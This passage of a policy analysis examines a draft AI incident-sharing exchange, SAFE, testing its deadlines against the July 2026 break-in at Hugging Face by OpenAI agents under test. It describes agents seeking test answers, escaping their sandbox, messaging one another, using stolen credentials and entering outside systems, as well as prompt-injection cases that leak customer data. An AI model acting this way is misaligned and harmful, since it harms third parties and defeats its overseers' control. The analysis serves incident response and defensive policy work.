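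The evidence is also dangerous to keep. In this example, it includes clients' bank details and a working key to the mailbox, so anyone who stole the file could repeat the attack. The firm should cancel the key and record which key it was. TinyFish adds that people who sue a member could demand the evidence in court.

### When the clock starts

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the length of each period but not when it begins. If it began when Anthropic's own cases were discovered, on Friday, July 24, a report to SAFE would have been due on Thursday, July 30, the day Anthropic published its account. If it began with the event itself, the report on the oldest break-in, from April, would have been about three months late.

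A reporting deadline that ran from the date of the event would discourage companies from searching their old logs, since any old incident they found would already be overdue. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it favors companies that never check their logs. The draft could count from discovery and also require members to check their agents' records at regular intervals.

Discovery can also happen in stages. In a comment under the CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores recalls that a cloud firewall caught ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, as it escaped. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and traced the activity to its own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with its training records. If the reporting deadline runs from the first alert, members will have to report before they know that an agent was involved, but if it runs from proof,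 they can delay reporting by investigating slowly. It seems best for the deadline to run from a reasonable suspicion that an agent was responsible, as long as members can correct their first report without embarrassment.

### What makes an exposure "credible"

The 72-hour notice depends on the word "credible", which could mean anything from a real possibility to near certainty. If the accounting firm's agent emails bank details to a stranger, the exposure is clearly credible. But the agent might instead put them in a folder that anyone with the link can open, and an employee might restrict access six hours later. If there is no record of who opened the folder, the firm can't tell whether anyone saw the details.

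A high standard of proof would leave the clients uninformed when the logs are poor, while a very low one would produce so many warnings that people stopped reading them. The draft could call an exposure credible when there is evidence that an outsider could have reached the data, whether or not anyone did. The open folder would then require a notice, but a misdirected email that the mail server blocked would not.

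It also matters whose customers are meant. If the database that Anthropic's model reached described the victim's customers, Anthropic would have had no relationship with them and perhaps no way to contact them. Only the victim could have warned them, and only after hearing from Anthropic. If the victim wasn't a SAFE member, the 72-hour deadline wouldn't have applied to it.

### Who reports when several companies are involved

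The draft invites model developers, deployers, and cloud and tool providers to join, according to Axios, so several members could be involved in the same event. The published accounts give no rule for which of them reports it. A report on the accounting firm's leak could come from the firm, the harness vendor, the mail tool supplier, the model developer or the cloud provider.

If each of them had to file, SAFE would get the fullest record but would have to work out that the five reports described one event. If only the first to learn of the leak had to file, everyone would have a reason not to be first. The deployer is probably the best choice to lead, because it set the permissions and knows whose data the agent could reach. But it often has the fewest logs, so the other members would have to be required to supply theirs.

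That arrangement fails when the deployer is not a member, and few small accounting firms are likely to join. The harness vendor might then be the only company with a duty to report, and its contract with the firm might forbid it from sharing the emails that explain the leak. A member that built an agent on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, none of which had joined the alliance by October, could report what the agent did, but SAFE could not require the model's developer to help explain why.

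As Axios words it, the duty covers incidents in which "an AI system" enters a third party's system without authorization. That could include break-ins by criminals using AI models, as well as those by members' own agents. A company that hosts a model may see such crimes happen. If hosting companies had to report every case, SAFE could receive far more reports about ordinary crime than about agents that failed, but with no reports at all, other members would not learn of attacks that matter to them. The draft could limit the full duty to agents that a member builds, runs or supplies, and ask hosting companies for a regular summary of criminal use.

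## How confidential reports would become public findings

Reports to SAFE would stay confidential, so other companies would learn from them only through the conclusions of SAFE's reviewers. According to SiliconANGLE, SAFE would first analyze the reports, then notify affected parties, flag control failures that recur across its membership and issue recommendations based on the incidents rather than on vendors' guidance.

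A written warning may do little for companies with similar agents, because each one still has to work out what to change. The drafters therefore want SAFE to publish tests, recommended settings and other material that engineers can run or install.

### Intake

The August announcements say little about what would happen after a report arrived. Reviewers would at least have to merge reports about the same event, remove working credentials and check whether every victim had been notified. If two reports listed the same attacker's address, reviewers might also find a third victim that neither reporting company knew about.

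The Frontier Model Forum's May brief cautions that a body that can receive reports may still lack the capacity to act on them, and recommends matching staff and procedures to the expected volume. SAFE's volume would be uneven. A flaw in a popular tool could bring dozens of reports in one week, when the engineers best able to review them would be busy repairing their own systems.

### A pattern that neither company could see

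Reviewers would examine each incident across the operating stack, meaning everything an agent depends on to work. The Linux Foundation names seven layers: models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and supply chain dependencies. The alliance's home page lists the harness as a separate layer, which makes eight.

Two hypothetical incidents show the purpose of such a review. A travel agency's AI agent, which answers customers' email, reads a message containing a hidden instruction and sends passport scans to an outside address. A week later, a dental clinic's agent reads a referral letter with a similar instruction and sends out a list of patients. The agency decides that its model is too easily manipulated and switches to another. The clinic blames an outage at the company that supplies its filter against such instructions.

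| Layer | Travel agency | Dental clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Followed the hidden order | A different model, which also followed it |
| Safeguards | The filter was too slow to return a verdict | The filter was out of service |
| Harness | Passed the message on without a verdict | Passed the letter on without a verdict |
| Tools | The mail tool could write to anyone | The mail tool could write to anyone |
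| Runtime environment | A vendor's cloud | The clinic's own server |
| Monitoring | An alert the next morning | No alert |
| Human operations | Nobody checked outgoing mail | A receptionist checked a weekly sample |
| Supply chain | Harness from vendor X, default settings | Harness from vendor X, default settings |

In both cases, the harness treated a missing verdict as permission. Each company had seen this happen once and taken it for bad luck. Reviewers with both reports could see that the two harnesses came from the same vendor and had the same default. Both cases also involved unrestricted mail tools, but existing guidance already warns about those.

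Two cases could still be a coincidence. If vendor X supplied 80% of members, two unrelated incidents would both involve its harness 64% of the time, compared with 1% if it supplied 10%. Reviewers would therefore need to know how many members use the product without trouble, which incident reports don't show. In this case, they could settle the question more directly by turning off a filter on a test system and checking whether the harness still passed messages on.

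They would also have to notice the match. The clinic, which blamed its filter supplier, might never have mentioned the harness if the report form had no field for it. In CircleID, Accascina argues that whoever builds the system will decide "what evidence matters and what remains unseen". Designing the report form involves this kind of decision, because a layer without a field would rarely show up in a pattern.

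### Turning the incident into a test

The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, reference configurations and incident response guidance. In the invented case, the reference configuration would make the harness hold any message without a verdict, and a detection rule would raise an alarm if one got through anyway. A machine-readable policy would block mail to unapproved addresses after the agent had read unchecked text. Engineers could write this policy in Cedar, a language for access rules that NVIDIA says Amazon contributed to the alliance. The response guidance might tell a company to stop outgoing mail first and then list every message that had skipped the filter.

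For the test, SAFE could use RAMPART, a free tool that Microsoft released in May 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents it as a way to turn incidents into tests that run every time developers change an agent. Once the developer has written a small program to connect RAMPART to the agent, RAMPART plants an attack in a document or message, gives the agent an ordinary task and checks what it does. The sample in the *RAMPART Documentation* asks an agent to summarize quarterly reports and checks whether it uses the email tool. As Microsoft's *Overview* explains, a run counts as unsafe if the attack achieves its aim.

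The travel agency's agent is supposed to send email, so its test would have to check the recipient. A developer would switch off the filter, put a harmless copy of the hidden instruction in a test mailbox and ask the agent to answer the latest message. If the agent sent anything to a dummy outside address, the run would count as unsafe.

Models don't behave the same way every time, so RAMPART can repeat a test. The example in Microsoft's *CI Integration* runs ten trials and passes the agent if at least 80% are safe, but the same page contradicts this by stating that any unsafe trial fails the whole group. An agent that leaks in one run out of ten, on average, would pass 93% of the time under the 80% rule, but only 35% of the time if every trial had to be safe. Even under the stricter rule, an agent that leaks once in 50 runs would usually pass ten trials, and a 95% chance of catching it would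 require about 150. SAFE would have to publish a number of trials and a pass mark with each test. A pass mark of 80% is far too low for passport scans.

The harness's default is easier to test. When a message has no verdict, the harness either holds it or passes it on, so one trial should be enough.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told CyberScoop that reproducing a reported flaw, finding variants of it and retesting them after a fix had taken a week by hand but took hours with RAMPART (*Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*). This is Microsoft's account of its own tool, but the emphasis on variants is right, because a vendor could otherwise pass a published test by blocking its exact wording.

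RAMPART's coverage is most mature for prompt injection, but not every incident involves it. An open internet connection was behind Anthropic's break-ins, for example. A useful test for that problem would try to reach an outside server before each exercise and cancel the exercise if it connected.

### Who would see what

| Audience | What it would get | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange | Members' confidential reports | How much of the preserved evidence members would hand over |
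| Affected parties | Notice of the event | Whether they would learn what the review concluded |
| Members | Recurring control failures and recommendations | Whether they would get these before the public |
| Government observers | A place in SAFE without control over it | Whether they could read individual reports |
| The public | Members' preliminary reports, and SAFE's findings "where appropriate" | Who would decide what is appropriate |

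Reviewers would need more than a summary to find a missing verdict. Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that experts could choose better controls with access to the "flight recorders" after an accident. But the travel agency's records would contain the stolen passport scans, and giving them to SAFE would create another copy for someone to steal. Reviewers could usually work from a version that omits the scans but keeps the sequence of events intact.

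If members learned about vendor X's default before everyone else, other users of the same harness would remain exposed. This was also the objection to Project Glasswing's original rule. Accascina's rule is "reports confidential, lessons public". He points out that many people outside any list of members build AI, and that their failures can eventually harm the members too.

Accascina would give governments and international bodies no veto and no access to confidential reports. They would help define the types of incident, design the tests and spread lessons with the names removed. That seems a reasonable role for observers, but a government that can't see the reports can't confirm that SAFE has read them correctly.

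### Corrections without a veto

Under Accascina's proposal, a company could correct a finding about its own incident but not veto it. For example, the travel agency could insist that the filter had two seconds to answer, not five, and could ask SAFE to leave out the address of a server that was still exposed. But it could not remove the conclusion that the harness let an unchecked message through.

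Some corrections would change the lesson. If the agency showed that its own staff had altered the harness's settings, the case against the default would rest on the clinic alone, and SAFE should withdraw or weaken the finding. A workable rule would require evidence with each correction and leave the decision to reviewers who don't work for the company.

Vendor X has the most to lose, and it may not have filed either report. It might prefer a recommendation to "check that your filter is available" over one telling users to change its default. Vendor X should share any right to correct facts, but like the other companies, it should have no veto. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor "or industry segment" would control SAFE's findings. The promise about industry segments is harder to keep, because reviewers from five competing harness vendors could all prefer to blame the filter.

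TinyFish objects that reports would go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent third party. The Linux Foundation's role as host only partly addresses this objection, because the foundation has taken a side in the debate over open models. Independence would therefore require that reviewers step aside when their employer's product is involved, and that customers and outside researchers have votes.

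Accascina wants public institutions such as the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, to take part from the start. He cites the precedent of ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a US government process that began in 1998, and he argues that it lacked the international legitimacy to match its role until 2016. The comparison exaggerates SAFE's likely power, because the internet needs a single system of names, while several incident exchanges can coexist. But he is right that a pilot run by the founding members would fix the categories early, and that later members would find them hard to change.

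### What removing names hides

TinyFish describes SAFE's planned publications as de-identified, meaning they would not reveal who had the incident. As of August, the draft listed de-identification as a principle but gave no method for it.

Readers would lose almost nothing if the finding left out the travel agency's name, but without vendor X's name, users of that harness would not know they had a setting to change. SAFE should therefore treat product names differently from the names of companies that report. That will be awkward when a vendor reports a failure of its own product, because naming the product would identify the vendor.

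Without names, readers also can't tell whether five incidents happened at five companies or all at one. SAFE could publish the number of companies behind each pattern without identifying them.

Some incidents are too unusual to anonymize by removing names. An account of models that escaped a pre-release test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models would still have pointed to OpenAI and Hugging Face. The draft's publication rule also weakens anonymity. If the travel agency had to publish a preliminary report about its leak, anyone could match that report to an anonymous SAFE finding a few months later. Anonymity would mostly protect near misses and incidents that a member had a valid reason not to publish.

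Anonymity can also be lost after publication. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts criticize the Five Safes, a framework that government agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK use when they release data derived from personal information. They object, among other things, that it treats the risk of disclosure as fixed and doesn't require anyone to reassess it. They were writing about personal data, but the risk can change for incident findings too, because a lawsuit or news story may later supply the date or detail that identifies the company.

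SAFE could wait until it had several similar incidents, then publish them together without exact dates. The delay would do little harm for common failures, but with a rare and dangerous one, SAFE would be waiting for another victim. It would be better to publish the test and the recommended setting immediately and withhold the account of what happened, or to ask the company for permission to name it. SAFE should not promise anonymity in such cases, because it probably couldn't keep the promise.

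### What outsiders could check

The Linux Foundation quotes the draft's maxim that "trust is not a security control". By the same standard, readers should be able to check SAFE's findings without having to trust SAFE. A published test would partly allow this, since anyone with vendor X's harness could run it and see whether unchecked messages got through. But outsiders still couldn't check whether this failure is common, or whether SAFE was right to put it ahead of others, because those claims depend on reports they can't read.

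To judge the public findings, readers would need to know how many reports SAFE had received, how many it had reviewed and how it had chosen which to review. For each pattern, they would need the number of incidents and companies, any cases that didn't fit, and other explanations the reviewers had considered. SAFE could publish most of this without naming anyone, though small numbers would sometimes make a company identifiable.

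An outside auditor could check the rest by reading a sample of the confidential reports and stating publicly whether the findings followed from them. SAFE could also publish a hash of each report on arrival, as Anthropic does for the software flaws its models find. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had altered a report or left it out. A hash can't show that a report was accurate, so the auditor would still need to compare some reports with the original logs.

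### What other channels publish

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a confidential information exchange. Under a March 2025 agreement, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws in their most advanced models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement lets recipients use this information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the firms have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

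The Forum publishes far less than SAFE proposes to. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" without describing any, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and the Forum considers some of its tools too sensitive to release. SAFE could not simply replace the Forum, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum but have stayed out of the alliance.

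MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, has a scheme closer to SAFE's. Anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymized data. MITRE (2025) also planned to add what it learned to ATLAS, its knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. SAFE could likewise share details with a small group and publish general patterns for everyone.

The AI incident databases are built from published reports. For each incident, the AI Incident Database lists the reports' titles, the outlets that published them, and how long the first report took to appear. A reader who doubts an entry can look up the original story. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards this autumn, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database had numbered by the end of July. One OECD entry concerns an actress who sued an AI company for using her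 identity, so the total covers much more than agents and security.

Public sources make entries easier to check, but the totals still don't measure how often AI fails. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February through April. Atherton (2026) counted 148 for the next three months, a 36% rise, but many entries came from searches through older reporting, including a concentrated collection from Kosovo. SAFE's totals would have a similar problem because they would rise whenever new members joined or existing members searched their old logs.

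News reports also rarely include details like the missing filter verdict, and most near misses never reach the news. SAFE's confidential reports could supply both. For incidents that were already public, SAFE could link its findings to the database entries, so readers could compare at least those findings with an independent account.

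## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion measured against the draft rules

In July 2026, just before the SAFE draft came out, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The intrusion is the best-documented case for testing the draft. Both companies later published detailed accounts, with enough dates to work out when SAFE reports would have been due and whether anyone could have used them.

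The test is slightly generous to the draft. Hugging Face helped write it, and the drafters already knew how the case had ended.

### What happened and who was told

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

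OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that supplies most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Agents leave one another messages on an internal server, reach the internet without approval and use strangers' Hugging Face credentials | An OpenAI team, which saw messages and internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
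| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the internal server | OpenAI's security responders |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software | JFrog, which makes the software |
| July 8 and 9 | Agents reach the internet again and break into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Apparently nobody |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
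| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | The public |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's security responders |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which counts about 17,600 actions and identifies five customer datasets that the agents reached. Hugging Face found no alterations in the software it had shipped to users, though Dubach points out that the agents had obtained permission to make changes.

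Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model had powered the attack and that it had informed law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned on July 20 that it was responsible for the intrusion. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out. By then, Hugging Face had been in touch with the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause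 investigations*.

### Three starting points for the deadlines

SAFE members would have four business days to file a first confidential report, 30 days to file a public one and 90 days to report the status of repairs. The published accounts of the draft don't make clear when these periods begin, so OpenAI's reports could have been due on very different dates.

| Start | First report to SAFE | Public report | Status of repairs |
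|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, when agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials | June 1 | June 25 | August 24 |
| July 5, when OpenAI found the compromised server | July 9 | August 4 | October 3 |
| July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | July 24 | August 19 | October 18 |

### A report by June 1

The earliest report would have been the most useful, but OpenAI was probably in no position to write it.

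On May 26, agents in a research run found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create files and a small application on the platform. This fits the draft's description of an AI system entering a third party's system without authorization, since finding a credential doesn't give permission to use it. One agent had already used an exposed credential on May 13 to look for a file, so an even earlier start date is defensible.

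Around May 26, a team inside OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's description of what the team saw doesn't mention the Hugging Face accounts. If the deadline ran from the event, it could easily have passed before anyone knew there was something to report. If it ran instead from a reasonable suspicion, what the team saw would have given OpenAI a reason to check where the agents had gone, and the records OpenAI later used to reconstruct the events might have led it to Hugging Face in early June.

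The notice to Hugging Face would then have mattered more than the report to SAFE. Hugging Face could have canceled the six credentials, warned their owners and looked for others. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform, and agents later used some of them in the intrusion. A recent notice that agents were collecting such credentials would have given Hugging Face good reason to search its public datasets first.

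That might not have been enough. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion. The intrusion also relied on unreported flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and agents that spent days looking for a way in might have found another.

A public report on June 25 could also have helped other laboratories. OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records and find its three incidents, and a June report might have had the same effect. OpenAI's full account of the May events came on August 26, two months after SAFE's date for a preliminary one.

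### A report two days before the intrusion

By July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. The draft probably would not have required a report, because the server belonged to OpenAI and the four reportable events all involve a third party. The takeover could have qualified only as one of the "certain near misses" that Axios mentions, and no published account confirms that near misses would have the same four-day deadline.

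"Near miss" would also have been wrong, because it implies that nothing had happened yet. Agents had been reaching the internet since May and had already used other people's accounts. The responders didn't know this. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board, and its significance, "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. Yet the on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert had linked the scanning to agents using the server as a message board, so the information had been inside the company for over a week without reaching the people who needed it.

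If OpenAI had nevertheless filed a report on the last permitted day, Thursday, July 9, SAFE's reviewers would have had only Friday to read it before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday. The report would have described a damaged server and a repair. Nothing the responders are known to have seen pointed to Hugging Face, so the reviewers would have had no particular company to warn. The application on Modal would already have been compromised, since agents first ran their own commands there on July 9.

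A good reviewer could have called OpenAI and asked whether the agents could still reach the internet. That question mattered because OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were online again within a day. But SAFE could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests or even to check. A warning would have worked only if OpenAI had taken an outsider's question more seriously than its own alerts.

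### What OpenAI published after July 20

Once OpenAI knew that it was responsible, it moved faster than the draft would have required. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. A confidential report on July 24 would have reached SAFE three days after its public announcement.

The announcement by OpenAI (2026) on July 21 would probably have qualified as the preliminary public report, 29 days early, but it omitted the name of the software through which the agents had reached the internet and the other outside accounts they had used. OpenAI added both on July 28, when it said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more during other tests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this short update with Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction and noted that nobody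 outside OpenAI knew exactly when the company had realized its role. That information came in the August 26 report, a week after SAFE's deadline for a preliminary account.

Hugging Face later corrected its early account of how long the intrusion lasted and who had set up the application on Modal. The corrected version separates about four and a half days of activity overall from two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems. Dubach defends such changes if each is dated, because readers can then see what a company knew and when. Forlini writes that Hugging Face "quietly" updated its text to clarify that Modal itself was not hacked. SAFE would do well to require a dated list of corrections, since other companies may already have acted on the first version.

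The draft's 72-hour notice to customers would have been harder to meet. If Hugging Face had to send it, and the period began when it cut off the agents on July 13, the notice would have been due on July 16, while the company was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly. That was a sensible substitute, because people are better protected by a broad warning within three days than by waiting 14 days for an exact list. Under a strict reading of the draft, though, the warning might not count as notice.

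The draft gave the owners of the exposed credentials a weaker claim to a warning. They were individual users of Hugging Face and other services, so they were not OpenAI's customers, and many were probably not organizations. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services. The services would then have had to pass the warning on, and the reported terms set no deadline for doing so.

Only the last deadline would have required more than OpenAI had already provided by August. Its technical report lists repairs it had made and others it was still working on, including a tool to halt tests across the whole company. A SAFE member would have had to report again on the unfinished repairs by October 18.

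### What the disclosure to JFrog achieved

The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages and supplies them to other programs. OpenAI ran its own copy. It reported one Artifactory flaw to JFrog on July 6, a day after finding the compromised server, and reported others after the intrusion came to light.

This part of the response worked well because both companies knew what to do. OpenAI already had a written policy for reporting flaws to vendors. The company says the policy assigns a program manager to coordinate and requires a security engineer to review anything an automated system finds. OpenAI's staff had no equally clear way to report that agents were exchanging messages. As a result, JFrog heard about a flaw within a day, but OpenAI's own response leaders didn't know about behavior that colleagues had seen in May.

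JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on July 27, announced a fixed version for all customers. The company had already protected its cloud customers and told those who ran their own copies to upgrade. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the release notes. If the flaw from July 6 was among them, the fix took at most three weeks, well within the 90 days that many finders then allowed.

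The warning also spread to people who had no connection with either company. On July 31, the Dutch national cybersecurity center issued an advisory, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* ("Vulnerabilities fixed in JFrog Artifactory", 2026), which linked to OpenAI's account of the incident. A Dutch hospital that ran Artifactory could have installed the update without knowing what OpenAI's agents had done.

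But the disclosure on July 6 did not prevent the intrusion, because the agents got out again through a separate flaw that neither company knew about. OpenAI had brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6 with the known weakness blocked. Less than two days later, agents were using that server to reach the internet. JFrog later praised the partnership for getting OpenAI onto a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. If JFrog was counting from July 5, that system was protected only against the flaws people had found by then.

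In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of another Artifactory flaw that attackers were reportedly exploiting. It affected every release in that version series before 7.161.20, including the one JFrog had issued in July, so customers who had updated promptly had to update again.

A CVE record also leaves out nearly everything that made this case unusual. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* rates the severity of an Artifactory flaw at 8.8 out of 10, credits a person at OpenAI with finding it, and lists how it was discovered as "UNKNOWN". The record doesn't show whether an agent found the flaw or used it against anyone. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither company had confirmed whether the agents had exploited the flaws listed on July 27. In August, OpenAI matched one identifier, CVE-2026-66384, to an attack on its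 own infrastructure that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The CVE system exists to tell people what to patch, so none of this is a fault in it. But another laboratory could have installed every Artifactory update and still not known that its agents might leave messages for one another, or that an impossible task could push them toward other companies' systems.

### What the rules would have changed

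SAFE did not exist in July, and OpenAI had not joined the alliance by late October, so the draft would have placed no duty on OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had been a member, the deadlines would have changed little after July 20. Before that date, their effect would have depended on whether someone recognized the events as reportable.

A written list of reportable events might have helped. An engineer who sees an agent on the internet without permission may regard it as a broken test. If a rule requires a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system, the engineer has to find out whether it did. In May, checking this would have led the engineer to Hugging Face.

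The draft's list is too narrow to do this reliably, because it omits an agent's takeover of its operator's own server. OpenAI's new internal plan is broader. Under it, attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents would trigger escalation whether or not a third party is involved. Those triggers would have covered the signals in May and June as well as the compromised server. SAFE could adopt similar triggers for near misses without asking members to report every broken test.

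OpenAI also argues that better monitoring would have been enough. It writes that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been faster than any warning from an exchange. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying these events. An alert also doesn't ensure that people will stop a test. On June 27, the monitoring tool worked and people responded, but they let the test continue.

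Why they did so may be the most valuable lesson for other companies, but it is still the least documented. OpenAI wrote in August that it was continuing to review how it had handled the early signals. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation organization METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, involved six days of work at OpenAI and concentrated on the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13, after the main warnings. SAFE's list of evidence to preserve includes human interventions, so reviewers under SAFE could at least have asked who made the decision on June 27 and what they knew.

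The exchange could also have helped by comparing reports. Suppose OpenAI had reported the compromised server on July 9 and Hugging Face had reported its intrusion by July 17, four business days after it cut off the agents. If both reports had included technical records, a reviewer might have seen the name of OpenAI's server in each and identified the source three days before OpenAI's request to cancel credentials revealed it.

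Those three days might have allowed OpenAI to stop the tests before July 19, when agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its own computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. That would have required OpenAI to report an event that the draft may not cover, Hugging Face to find the server's name in time, and a reviewer to compare the two files on the day the second one arrived. Even then, the intrusion into Hugging Face would already have been over.

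### Whether the Anthropic incidents follow the same pattern

Anthropic's three incidents that summer suggest that other companies besides OpenAI also discovered such problems late. In one of the six test runs involved, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents at the time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. It also mentions a case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on August 4, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Vulnerability disclosure would have revealed little about Anthropic's three incidents, in which the models exploited only simple weaknesses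 such as poor passwords.

These cases are too few and too similar to show how often agents cause incidents. All of them come from tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and we know about them because the testers chose to publish them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. An accounting firm using an email agent would have different failures and probably much poorer records.

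Both companies took much longer to discover incidents than to disclose them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, 68 days after the earliest reported use of a stranger's Hugging Face credential on May 13, and went public one day later. Anthropic took about three months to discover the oldest of its three incidents, from April, and six days to publish it. SAFE's deadlines would mostly apply after discovery, when both companies were already moving quickly. The longer delay arose because the companies weren't looking for incidents. Anthropic identified all three by the day after it began searching its records.

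## How an incident exchange differs from vulnerability disclosure

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in JFrog's software and then broke into Hugging Face. JFrog learned what to repair through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Other laboratories needed to know how agents under test had come to attack an outside company. SAFE is an attempt to get them that kind of information, and it would work differently from CVD at almost every step.

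| | Vulnerability disclosure | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A flaw in a product, even if nobody has exploited it | An event, such as an agent entering another company's system, or certain near misses |
| Reporter | Usually an outside finder | A member, usually about its own agent |
| First to hear | The product's maker | The affected organization |
| Start of the clock | The finder's report to the maker | Unclear, perhaps the member's discovery of the event |
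| End | A patch | A repaired control or a changed practice |
| Day 90 | Under the best-known policy, the finder publishes even without a patch | The member reports how far repairs have got |
| Public record | Affected versions, severity, the fix and a CVE number | The member's own account, and SAFE's findings without company names |
| Pressure to comply | The finder's threat to publish | Membership, with no penalty in the reported terms |

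### Why the steps differ

Most of these differences follow from where the evidence is. The harness from the invented vendor X passes on unchecked messages whenever a company's filter fails. An outsider could discover that default by running the harness, and could report it without knowing any of vendor X's customers. But once an attacker's message has gone through at the travel agency, the proof is in the agency's logs. An outsider might see passport scans for sale without knowing which agent leaked them. SAFE therefore has to rely on companies to report their own incidents.

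Under CVD, the vendor hears first because it usually has to write the patch. After an incident, the victim should hear first because it has to change its passwords. The starting date is also easier to establish under CVD because both sides have a copy of the finder's message. Under SAFE, only the member would know when its staff first suspected an agent.

A patch has a version number, so users can check whether they have it, but a changed practice is harder to verify. If the travel agency decides that an employee will review outgoing mail, the employee may stop within a month without anyone outside the agency noticing.

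Project Zero's old policy and SAFE both set a 90-day deadline. Under Project Zero's policy, publicity came last, but under SAFE the public would usually have a preliminary report by day 30. A SAFE member that admitted on day 90 to unfinished repairs would therefore have less to lose than a vendor did under Project Zero's policy.

### One event, two reports

SAFE would leave members' other duties in place. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", which fits the Linux Foundation's promise to respect existing obligations. A member that had reported to SAFE would still have to give a software vendor any notice required by contract or law. Much of CVD is custom rather than duty, so these promises don't strictly cover it, but nothing in the reported terms would stop a member from following CVD as well as reporting to SAFE.

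Suppose a member discovers on a Monday that its agent escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw in another company's package server, then copied files from a university. The member should tell the university as soon as possible. The vendor needs a private report with the version number and the steps that trigger the flaw. OpenAI, for example, prefers to use a vendor's security email or a private report on GitHub, and avoids public trackers by default. The member's first report to SAFE would be due on Friday, almost certainly before a patch exists.

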